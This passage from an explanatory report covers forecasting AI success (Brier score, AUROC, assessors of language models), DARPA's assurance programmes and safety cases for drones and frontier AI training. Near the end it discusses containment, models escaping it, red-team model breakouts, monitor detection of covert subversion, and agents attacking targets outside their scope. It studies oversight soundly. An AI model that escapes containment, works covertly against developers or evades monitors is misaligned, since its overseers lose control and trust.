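where p is the forecast probability of success and v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

With no pattern to use, the best forecast for system A is 0.8 for every task, which scores

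0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16.

For system B, an operator can forecast 1 for the recognisable successes and 0 for the rest, which scores 0. Ignoring the pattern and forecasting 0.7 for all of B's tasks would score 0.21. All three forecasts are calibrated, but an operator can use only the one that scores 0 to decide which tasks to give the system.

Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the two constant forecasts and 1 for the perfect one.

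The Brier score also depends on how often the system succeeds. Forecasting the overall success rate s for every task scores s(1 − s), which is 0.16 for system A but only 0.01 for a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. For a system that always fails, this forecast scores a perfect 0. This dependence can mislead, as an experiment described in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* shows. An assessor forecast the success of four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model, at reformatting data. Its score improved from 0.144 for the smallest model to 0.125 for the largest, but the success rate also rose, from 52 to 69 per cent. For both models, the assessor's score was about 42 per cent lower than the score from always forecasting the model's overall success rate, so the largest model was more accurate but not really easier to forecast.

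How predictable a system is depends on who is forecasting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any forecaster in a set F can achieve. With the Brier score, this is

Q = min E[(p̂ − v)²], over all p̂ in F,

where p̂ is a forecaster and F contains those that someone could build with a given budget. A's 0.16 is therefore not necessarily permanent, since a better forecaster might find a pattern in the failures that others have missed.

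A few facts about the agent and the task may be enough to forecast success. In a competition for simulated agents that had to find rewards, forecasting the same success rate for every agent and task scored 0.248, where lower is better. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding all the recorded task features lowered it to 0.148. Three of those features (the reward's size, distance and position) gave almost the same result, 0.154. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was attempting the task.

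### What people expect of language models

Operators often assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named large cities near a given place, answered science questions and reformatted information. The researchers worded the prompts for each kind of task in 15 ways. In one study they estimated how hard people expected each question to be, and in another they asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right.

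Expected difficulty helped predict failure, because the models did worse on questions that people thought were harder. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be relied on not to fail. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family answered 60 per cent of the easiest questions correctly, after allowing for guesses.

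Older models often failed to give any usable answer, so users could at least see that they had failed. Newer models, trained to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and they did not decline more often as questions got harder. Participants frequently accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could see were difficult. The models' errors and the participants' oversights were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, whose answers are easy to check.

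The title makes the result sound worse than it was. Newer models gave more correct answers overall, and on easy questions the study found more a lack of improvement than a decline. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, the researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner nevertheless summarised it as showing that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. "Less reliable" better describes the study's other finding, that wrong answers replaced refusals.

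These models are now old, and the study excluded systems that use tools or reason at length. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but called the examples anecdotal.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Of its 20 sets of questions, five made uniformly low demands on the model. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got between 89 and 98.9 per cent of these right. This suggests that models had become more reliable on easy questions but still made errors, although questions that score low on the paper's scales may not be the ones people expect to be easy. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key or the automated grading.

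### Forecasting from the demands of a task

The same researchers built a forecaster that compares what a question demands with what a model can do. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to "5+", for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the volume of work. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

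A small version of the model DeepSeek-R1, for example, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels of only 2 and 1 respectively, and the model answered 90.5 per cent of the set correctly. On the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems whose demands reach 4 or 5, it got 13.3 per cent.

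The researchers trained a separate assessor for each of 15 language models to forecast its success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these assessors with two alternatives that worked directly from the question's text. One used word embeddings, and the other was a language model trained to forecast success. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards more accurate models.

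| Assessor | Similar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On similar questions, the assessor that used the ratings did no better than the trained language model, but it took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. The ratings were more useful on unfamiliar questions. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing.

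Suppose a system succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks, the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold so that half the successes are accepted. Roughly 6 per cent of the accepted tasks will then fail if the AUROC is 0.84, and about 13 per cent if it is 0.75. Both are a large improvement on the 30 per cent that would fail if the operator accepted every task, but neither system is close to system B.

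Models also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the fuller tables of the study's preprint, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o remained fairly easy to forecast on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.826 compared with 0.882 on similar questions. For OpenAI's o1, a more accurate model that reasons at length before it answers, AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The researchers attribute this drop to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. If they are right, forecasting the failures of better models will require harder tests. All 15 models predate the March 2025 preprint, so the figures may not apply to current models.

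*Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) presents another method, which forecasts how often a prompt will work when only a few test cases are available. It treats each case as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and bases its initial estimate of that bias on how similar prompts performed on similar tasks. For a prompt that passes all five of its tests, the estimated success rate is 86 per cent if every rate was considered equally likely beforehand, but 68 per cent if the record of similar prompts counts as 20 earlier tests with 12 successes. The forecast helps someone decide whether to deploy a prompt, but it is an overall rate and doesn't identify which inputs will fail.

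### AI Quantified

DARPA opened a programme on this problem two years after ANSR. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a call for proposals dated 4 June 2024, asks for mathematical methods that take the results of some tests and accurately predict performance in scenarios that nobody has tested. The programme works at three levels:

- specific problems, where researchers hold back some test results and predict them from the rest;
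- classes of problems, where they predict how a model will respond to questions that need particular abilities;
- "natural classes", where they work in the other direction and choose the best model for a given class of problem, such as logical reasoning.

At the first level, predictions should be within 5 per cent of the test value. If that value is the average score on a batch of tasks, system A could meet the target easily. A forecast of 80 per cent would almost always be within 5 per cent of A's score on 1,000 new tasks, but it would not identify the roughly 200 tasks that A would fail. The target is much harder to meet if it applies to small groups of similar problems.

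One set of teams develops the theory and another tests it on openly available models. DARPA planned two 18-month phases and told bidders to assume a January 2025 start, which would put the end of the first phase in July 2026. Published results are still scarce. Kitware, which has a $3.7 million contract to run tests, describes its software MAGNET in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). MAGNET will check the theorists' predictions on large datasets, including deliberately difficult problems from outside the usual domain. The only publication Kitware mentions is a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what developers claim about a system and under what conditions. Kitware reports no forecast that has passed a check with these tools.

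It is still a hypothesis that an AI system's capabilities can be guaranteed, and DARPA's web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme presents it as one to test.

### New tasks and abstention

The most serious objection to assessors is that they learn from past tasks, while operators most need help with new ones. The results for new benchmarks support this objection, and researchers now test for the problem directly. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a public test of how well assessors forecast language models' performance, trains assessors on one large set of exam-style questions and also evaluates them on a different set of 5,761 questions.

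An assessor can abstain when it is unsure, and a person can take over the task. In the GPT-3 experiment, rejecting every task to which the assessor gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55.2 per cent on all tasks to 69.2 per cent on the remaining ones, so nearly a third of the remaining answers were still wrong. A higher threshold would have removed more failures but also more correct answers.

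Calibration gives this reply some support. On new benchmarks, the demand-based forecasts for o1 became much worse at separating successes from failures, but they differed from the actual success rates by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Such forecasts are less informative but not overconfident, so an operator who accepts only tasks with a forecast of at least 95 per cent would accept fewer tasks but should still see few failures. However, an average over many questions can conceal forecasts that are too high on one benchmark and too low on another, so an operator with a single new kind of task might see more failures than forecast.

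Abstention also works only if the assessor has some sign that a task is unfamiliar. The demand ratings could provide one, for example by showing that a question requires more logical reasoning than any in the training data. But they can't do this for a demand that has no scale, just as a runtime monitor misses a condition that none of its variables represents. The 18 scales don't fully cover navigation or anything visual.

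An assessor that rejects too many missions has the same drawback as a fallback that triggers too often. It avoids failures, but soldiers have to do the search themselves or it doesn't get done. An enemy could exploit this by making the streets look strange enough that the assessor rejects the mission. Abstention is therefore a good answer only when people have time to do the rejected work, and anyone who claims it has benefits should report the share of tasks accepted as well as the failure rate among them.

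### Forecasts against a specification

An assessor can make predictions of the form that ANSR asks for, against both a specification and a fitness model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* allows forecasts of any measurable outcome, including safety. For the drone, v could be 1 when a flight meets the specification φ and 0 otherwise, and a second assessor could forecast completeness or accuracy. The paper also defines a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which a system is expected to do well enough and the forecasts are accurate enough. This is a statistical counterpart to DARPA's assured region.

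The paper nevertheless presents forecasting as an alternative to verification, partly because general-purpose AI has no specification to verify against. The language-model studies avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. An answer key is a kind of specification, but it covers one response at a time, while φ covers everything the drone does for 300 seconds. So success at forecasting exam answers is only indirect evidence that anyone could forecast whether a flight will stay out of the keep-out zones.

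A system can also break a rule that it is able to follow. In AISI's tests, the agents that attacked targets outside their scope were able to stay within it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring an AI system's propensities (what it tends to do) alongside its capabilities, and forecasts of rule-breaking will probably need both.

Rare violations also make forecasts harder to evaluate and assessors harder to train. If the drone enters a keep-out zone on one flight in 1,000, forecasting a 99.9 per cent chance of success for every flight gives a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent even though the forecast does not identify any dangerous flight. An assessor trained on 10,000 flights would have only about ten violations to learn from. Forecasting the margin by which each flight passes or fails, instead of just the result, would help because the assessor could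 learn from every flight.

DARPA's wording does not specify how detailed the prediction has to be. If testers only need to predict how often a system will meet its specification, system A qualifies, because they can say in advance that it will do so on about 80 per cent of tasks. If they must predict which tasks, only B qualifies. This stricter reading is more useful to an operator who can choose when to launch. Evaluators could apply it by publishing the Brier score and AUROC of their pre-flight forecasts, along with the share of flights they would have approved.

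## Assurance arguments and the evidence behind them

Engineers use an assurance case to combine proofs, simulated flights, field trials and other evidence so that a commander can decide whether the drone may fly over a town. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, they often call the argument a safety case, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) do in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

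Interest in assurance arguments grew considerably after 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) lists later uses in medical devices, software and road vehicles.

### A collision case for the drone

Most assurance cases have the same parts:

- a top claim, which the author wants the reader to accept;
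- a strategy, the reasoning that divides the top claim into smaller ones;
- sub-claims, each narrow enough to check;
- evidence for the sub-claims;
- assumptions, which the author asks the reader to accept without evidence;
- defeaters, the reasons why a step might fail.

Suppose the top claim is that the drone collides on at most one daylight flight in 80. The drone's design domain limits the wind to 8 m per second and requires visibility of at least 2 km. The strategy is to add up distances. The planner keeps every path at least 5 m from the obstacles on the drone's map. If the map is wrong by less than 2 m and the drone strays less than 1.5 m from its path, the drone still clears every obstacle by at least 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 m.

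| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failures the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Planned paths stay at least 5 m from mapped obstacles | A mathematical proof | None |
| Map errors stay below 2 m | 2,995 simulated flights without a larger error | 1 flight in 1,000 |
| The drone strays less than 1.5 m from its path | 299 field trials without a larger deviation | 1 flight in 100 |
| The monitor lands the drone if the wind or visibility goes outside the limits | 299 staged departures from the limits, all caught | 1 departure in 100 |

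The case also assumes, from weather records, that conditions go outside the limits on at most one flight in ten, so the monitor fails when needed on at most one flight in 1,000. The total is 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.012, just below one in 80. Adding the rates is safe even if the failures are related, because overlap can only lower the true total. Each statistical bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that all three hold is at least 85 per cent.

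The field trials account for most of the total. Ten times as many simulated flights would lower it only to 0.0111, while ten times as many field trials would lower it to 0.003. This alone makes it useful to write the argument down, since a team that hadn't done so might well spend its money on more simulation.

The case supports a real clearance of only 1.5 m. For it to support the 5 m limit in the drone's specification, the planner would have to keep the drone 8.5 m from mapped obstacles, which would keep the drone out of many streets.

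Every row of the table has a possible defeater:

- the proof assumes an up-to-date map, but the map may reach the planner half a second late;
- the simulator may draw overhead wires thicker than they are, which makes them too easy to detect;
- the field trials may all have taken place in calm weather;
- the monitor lands the drone, but a landing in a busy street could itself cause a collision.

Philosophers distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. If the drone flew into a real wire that its map had put 3 m away, that would rebut the claim about map errors. The discovery that simulated wires are too thick would undercut the claim, because the simulations would no longer be evidence that the map is accurate, even though it might be. The engineers could then fly the drone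 past real wires to test the map, or exclude streets with overhead wires from the design domain.

### AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

The claim about map errors is the hardest to support because a neural network helps to draw the map. Researchers at the University of York published a method for such components in 2021 called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages:

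1. decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the network;
2. turn them into requirements on the network's performance and robustness;
3. specify and collect suitable data;
4. train the network and record the reasons for the design choices;
5. verify it on data that played no part in its development;
6. integrate it into the system and check that it still meets its requirements there.

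Each stage produces evidence and a section of argument that follows a template, and together the sections form a safety case for the network. For the drone, the second stage might require the network to locate any wall or wire within 50 m to an accuracy of 2 m, in rain and in dry weather. In the third stage, the team would then check whether the data contain enough examples of wires in rain. If the fifth stage shows that the network misses them, the team has to go back to the data or narrow the claim.

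AMLAS makes the training data part of the argument, which is its main advantage over older methods written for ordinary software. But it starts from safety requirements already derived for the whole system, so a team could complete all six stages with requirements that leave out wires.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021, concerns the reasoning in the whole case. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* that it favours deductive steps, in which the claim must be true if the sub-claims are. The sum of distances is meant to be such a step. With deductive steps, most of the uncertainty is in the evidence, where it is easier to see, rather than spread through the argument.

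A "side claim" explains why a step is valid. For the sum of distances, the side claim is that only map errors and straying can bring the drone closer to an obstacle than planned. This is false because a crane can swing across the street between two map updates, so the engineers need another sub-claim about moving obstacles. Without the side claim, reviewers might have checked all the evidence and still missed the crane.

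Assurance 2.0 also allows the case to be accepted only if its top claim has adequate support and no unresolved defeater could change the decision. Smaller doubts can remain as long as the authors record them.

### Outside the assured region

DARPA expected that nobody could analyse everything a neuro-symbolic drone might do before it flew. Its call therefore asked researchers to identify the assured region and the "regions of no-assurance", where the drone might meet its specification but nobody has shown that it does. It also asked them to make the assured region as large as possible relative to the "expected mission region", the part of the behaviour space that the specifications imply the mission will need. They had to estimate the risk outside the assured region and find ways to reduce it.

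The behaviour space includes the drone's speeds, positions and responses, but wind is enough to show the idea. The collision case covers winds up to 8 m per second. Suppose that 70 per cent of the missions the army expects to fly have winds that light. It could ground the drone for the other 30 per cent. If it wants to fly anyway, it needs a separate estimate for strong winds. Suppose testers have flown 59 trials in such winds without a collision, which allows a collision rate of up to 5 per cent. The bound for all missions is then

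0.7 × 0.0125 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.024,

or about one flight in 42. More than half of that comes from the missions outside the assured region.

Further trials or a better flight controller might extend the assured region to cover 90 per cent of missions. The engineers could not reuse the 5 per cent figure for the rest, because the strongest winds are probably the most dangerous. If 59 new trials in the remaining conditions also produced no collisions, the overall bound would fall to about 0.016, or one flight in 62.

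DARPA did not define how to measure the size of a region. If missions can involve winds of up to 16 m per second, a limit of 8 m per second covers half of the wind range but 70 per cent of the missions. Two teams could therefore report different coverage for the same drone. Counting missions is more useful to a commander, unless the enemy chooses to move on windy days.

### Combining evidence

Adding up failure rates works only if every item of evidence provides one. Engineers more often have several test results and want to know how confident they should be that a claim is true. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

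new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the map is accurate enough throughout the design domain, and engineers start with a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. The drone passes a set of simulated flights, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and then survives a computer search for failures, with a ratio of 20. If the two results are independent, the odds become

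0.25 × 10 × 20 = 50,

and the probability is 50/51, or about 0.98.

Suppose both tests use the same perception model, a program that imitates what the drone's camera sees. A flaw in that model can make both tests miss the same fault. For example, 500 of 10,000 faulty drone designs might be unable to detect thin wires, while the perception model draws every wire too thick. Those 500 designs would then pass each test 90 per cent of the time, as often as a sound design does.

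- In the simulated flights, 450 of the 500 pass, and so do 450 of the other 9,500. That is 9 per cent of all faulty designs, so the likelihood ratio is 90/9 = 10.
- In the search, 450 of the 500 pass and none of the others do. That is 4.5 per cent, so the ratio for the search alone is 90/4.5 = 20.
- Half of the 900 designs that passed the simulated flights cannot see thin wires. Of those 450, 405 also survive the search, which is 45 per cent of the 900. After the simulated flights, the search therefore has a ratio of only 90/45 = 2.

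The odds are now 0.25 × 10 × 2 = 5, which gives a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. The chance that the claim is false has risen from about one in 50 to one in six, even though the test results have not changed. A field trial past real wires would bring the probability back to 0.98 if its result had a likelihood ratio of 10, but further tests with the same perception model would add little.

The starting probability matters too, and it is usually a judgement.

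| Starting probability | If the items are independent | If they share a perception model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The probability that a claim is true also differs from the probability of a safe flight. Suppose there is a 0.98 probability that the drone collides on at most one flight in 1,000. If that claim is false, the collision rate could be slightly higher or much higher. If the drone would then collide on every flight, the overall risk would be 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1, or about one flight in 48. If the worst plausible rate is one in 20, the overall risk is about one in 500. The case should therefore include the worst plausible collision rate if its top claim is false.

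### Nimrod and the search for defeaters

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed key dangers. He found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of successful flying.

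This is the best-known example of confirmation bias in an assurance case. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a method that starts from the desired conclusion makes this more likely.

The usual reply is eliminative argument, in which the people making the case list the reasons the claim might be false, called defeaters, and try to rule out each one. Their confidence depends on which defeaters they have ruled out rather than on how much favourable evidence they have collected. Three hundred more flights in calm weather would add almost nothing to the drone's case because they would not rule out any of its defeaters. Assurance 2.0 adopts this approach and adds counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion.

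It is a good reply, but the list depends on who writes it. A team that already believes its drone is safe may list only the doubts it can answer. Listing hazards is also not enough if nobody resolves them. The Nimrod's developers left about 40 per cent of the hazards they had identified marked as open. Assurance 2.0's rule on unresolved defeaters could have stopped that safety case, but only if somebody had enforced it.

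Software can do some of the enforcing. Murugesan and colleagues describe part of CLARISSA, a set of tools that DARPA funded under a separate programme to speed up software certification. Whoever writes the case specifies an object, a property and an environment in each statement, such as "the flight software (object) is fit for purpose (property) in its intended surroundings (environment)". The tool translates the whole case into logical rules and tries to derive the top claim from them. If it cannot, it returns the unresolved defeaters.

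CLARISSA can also find contradictions, such as one statement that a system has no vulnerabilities and another that it has residual security risks. The team tried it on an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone, on surveillance missions. They wrote a rule that every assessment of the drone must be complete, and the tool found that the case did not establish this for the security assessment. A reviewer could miss a gap like that in a case with hundreds of statements.

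However, CLARISSA checks only the statements people enter, not the drone itself. If an engineer enters "simulated wires look like real wires" as a fact and it is false, the tool's reasoning can be valid and its conclusion still wrong. People also have to write the rules for what counts as a contradiction or as enough evidence. The team reports positive feedback from authors and evaluators, which is encouraging but does not show how many serious errors the tool finds or misses.

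### Confidence numbers

Critics also object that the numbers in assurance cases are often made up. Suppose a developer claims to be 95 per cent confident in each of a case's 20 steps. The confidence that every step holds is then 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, if the doubts are independent, and 95 per cent if they are all the same doubt. Raising the confidence in each step to 99 per cent raises the lower figure to 82 per cent, but few people can tell by introspection whether they are 95 or 99 per cent sure of something.

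Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They think no single measurement can express confidence in a case, so they assess it from three perspectives: the support for the claim, the defeaters and the residual doubts. This is more honest than giving a single number, but it makes two drones harder to compare, and the commander still has to make a yes-or-no decision.

Some of the numbers have a better basis than others, so it would be a mistake to throw them all out. The bound of one in 1,000 for map errors comes from 2,995 flights and a formula, while the prior of 0.2 is an opinion. Authors can keep the two kinds separate and try a range of values for the opinions, as in the table of starting probabilities. If the commander would make the same decision across the whole range, the choice of prior does little harm, but if the decision changes, the case needs more evidence.

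### A team paid to break the argument

An argument can also be accepted because nobody tries to disprove it. A reviewer who only reads the drone's assurance case can question its logic, but is unlikely to discover that the map is wrong near thin wires.

ANSR assigned a red team, acting as the enemy, to probe the assurance claims with attacks designed for neuro-symbolic systems, across the full expected mission region. The team also had to build the equipment for these tests. DARPA allowed bidders to combine algorithm development and assurance work in one proposal, but required a separate proposal for the red team's work.

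This is a stronger safeguard than asking authors to doubt themselves, because the red team succeeds when the argument fails. How well it works depends partly on how the authors word their claims. One badly mapped wire would refute the claim that map errors always stay below 2 m in the design domain. The claim that the drone collides on at most one flight in 80 is harder to refute because it is about an average. One collision does not refute it, and even several may not if the red team chose the conditions. An author who wanted to avoid embarrassment could therefore make only claims about averages. A red team should insist on some claims about particular conditions, which it can test directly.

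When a red team finds nothing, how much that result tells us depends on the team's effort and skill. The assurance case should record how many hours the team spent, what access it had and whether it could find planted faults.

### Keeping a case up to date

The defence framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed in 2025 makes the assurance case part of project management. Developers first describe the mission and the system, including foreseeable misuse, and define the claims. They also decide what evidence each claim will need and how people will review it. They then go through rounds of assessment and repair until the stakeholders accept the top claim. Once the system is in service, its operators monitor it, and the developers reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

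Settling the evidence in advance helps guard against confirmation bias, because a team can't choose the most flattering tests afterwards. A single assurance case also brings together reviews that are usually separate. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers looking for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without anyone asking whether a deceptive image could make it move dangerously. The proposal recommends red-teaming with such inputs, but leaves each programme to decide who does what.

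*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. These bodies expected evidence that included simulation and physical tests, explicit assumptions, and proof that human operators can intervene. They also wanted the assurance case to cover fallback modes and show that the safety system is independent of the AI. The drone's collision case would probably not satisfy them, because it doesn't cover operators, and if the monitor judges visibility with the same camera that the network uses, the two are not independent.

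A full case can become too large to manage. McGeorge and Glomsrud tried to write a single one for the safe navigation of an autonomous ferry and gave up. It needed too many parts with too many connections, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other the details. They divided it into contracts instead. Each contract pairs a guarantee G with a set of assumptions A, and a component satisfies it if G holds whenever everything in A does. Reviewers can then ask two things:

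- could the guarantee fail even if all the assumptions are true?
- could one component keep its guarantee while an assumption that relies on it is still false?

Asking the second question would reveal the late map, because the mapping software could meet its guarantee of accuracy even when the planner's assumption that the map was up to date was false.

Assurance cases also go out of date when engineers change the system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that updates part of a case automatically. The example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops when it becomes critical. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the tool runs a model checker on the robot's mathematical model. It then rewrites the argument, with one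 sub-claim and one result for each property. The tool does not yet have the planned monitors that would reopen a claim while the robot is working.

Automatic updating prevents copying errors, but it can't check whether a property expresses what its author intended. One property in the study is described as meaning that warning-level radiation "always triggers" the slower mode. Its formula requires only that the robot is in that mode at some moment when radiation is at the warning level. A robot that slowed down for the first warning but not for the next ten would satisfy it. The tool would still add the result to the assurance case after every change, and a reviewer who read only the English description would be misled.

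### Safety cases for training frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, came to safety cases later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do so. The idea became more urgent after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The following month, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they act as people intend, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

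OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

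The argument has to cover three safeguards: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment that limits what the model can reach, and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review should work. A member of another team looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company should start a plan to pause every affected run.

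The dissent report, in which someone who did not write the argument searches for defeaters, is the best part of the plan. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

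It is also harder to make a safety case for training than for a finished drone. Training keeps changing the network's weights, so evidence about last week's version may not apply to this week's. Containment can work even if the model behaves badly, but only while the model lacks the skill to escape, and training is meant to make it more skilled.

By November OpenAI reported that it had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, a kind of red team that DARPA did not have in 2022.

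Outsiders now have a part too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- training did not reward subversion, which means working covertly against the developers;
- demanding tests do not provoke it;
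- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a subversive model would have made three attempts by now, and monitors have an independent one-in-two chance of catching each. They would miss all three only 12.5 per cent of the time, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the model not being subversive. If the chance of catching each attempt is one in ten, they would miss all three 73 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. Apollo would be wise to establish how good the detection is before giving the clean record much weight.

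Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is more positive about the guidelines themselves. He doubts that they will be enough but thinks they would be far ahead of current practice if fully implemented.

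Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a rule for the whole industry. Under the rule, reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability level. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

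## Neuro-symbolic systems built to meet the definition

ANSR rests on the hypothesis that systems combining learning with symbolic reasoning will be robust, generalise to new situations and provide evidence for assurance. DARPA sketched one way to build them. Training alternates between adjusting a network's weights and searching for equations or a short program that could have produced the same data, until the program stops changing. Engineers could then check the program against a specification.

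DARPA's confidence came partly from two early results. In one, a system learned its control rules as a small program that engineers could verify, and it avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's mistakes about the positions of objects, and in several cases accuracy rose 30 to 40 per cent above the baseline.

In 2023 DARPA chose eight organisations to build such systems: Carnegie Mellon, Monash, Vanderbilt, the University of Central Florida, UC Berkeley, UCLA, the research institute SRI, and Collins Aerospace. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins also develop the assurance methods. Systems & Technology Research (STR) provides the test missions, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory evaluates the results. A separate evaluator is sensible because half the builders also work on assurance. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*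 gives its share of the funding as $5.4 million.

### The simulated neighbourhood

The teams train and test their drones in HAMERITT, a simulator that STR and Microsoft built for the programme. In *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024) explain that the simulator generates two files for each mission. One is the drone's briefing, which describes the targets, the search areas and the keep-out zones. The other sets the weather, the camera noise and the movements of every vehicle.

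The descriptions include details that symbolic reasoning can use. For example, if a neighbourhood has several identical red sedans, the file might add that the target has a white garage to its right. Keep-out zones can also be limited to certain times, so a mission designer can close a street for as long as the target is driving down it.

Teams can practise the drone's flying and vision separately. In flying practice, the drone receives a target's true position as soon as the target enters the camera's view. In vision practice, it follows a safe path that is certain to pass the targets.

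For the programme's first evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 mission variations, with different flight paths, altitudes, snow, rain, fog, wind and camera noise. Detecting a five-point loss in success takes about 3,000 independent missions, so the simulator could be used to test DARPA's 5 per cent target properly. But these missions were set in a suburb, which is easier than the dense town DARPA had in mind. Keno and colleagues planned to add a denser city and, later, field tests with a real drone.

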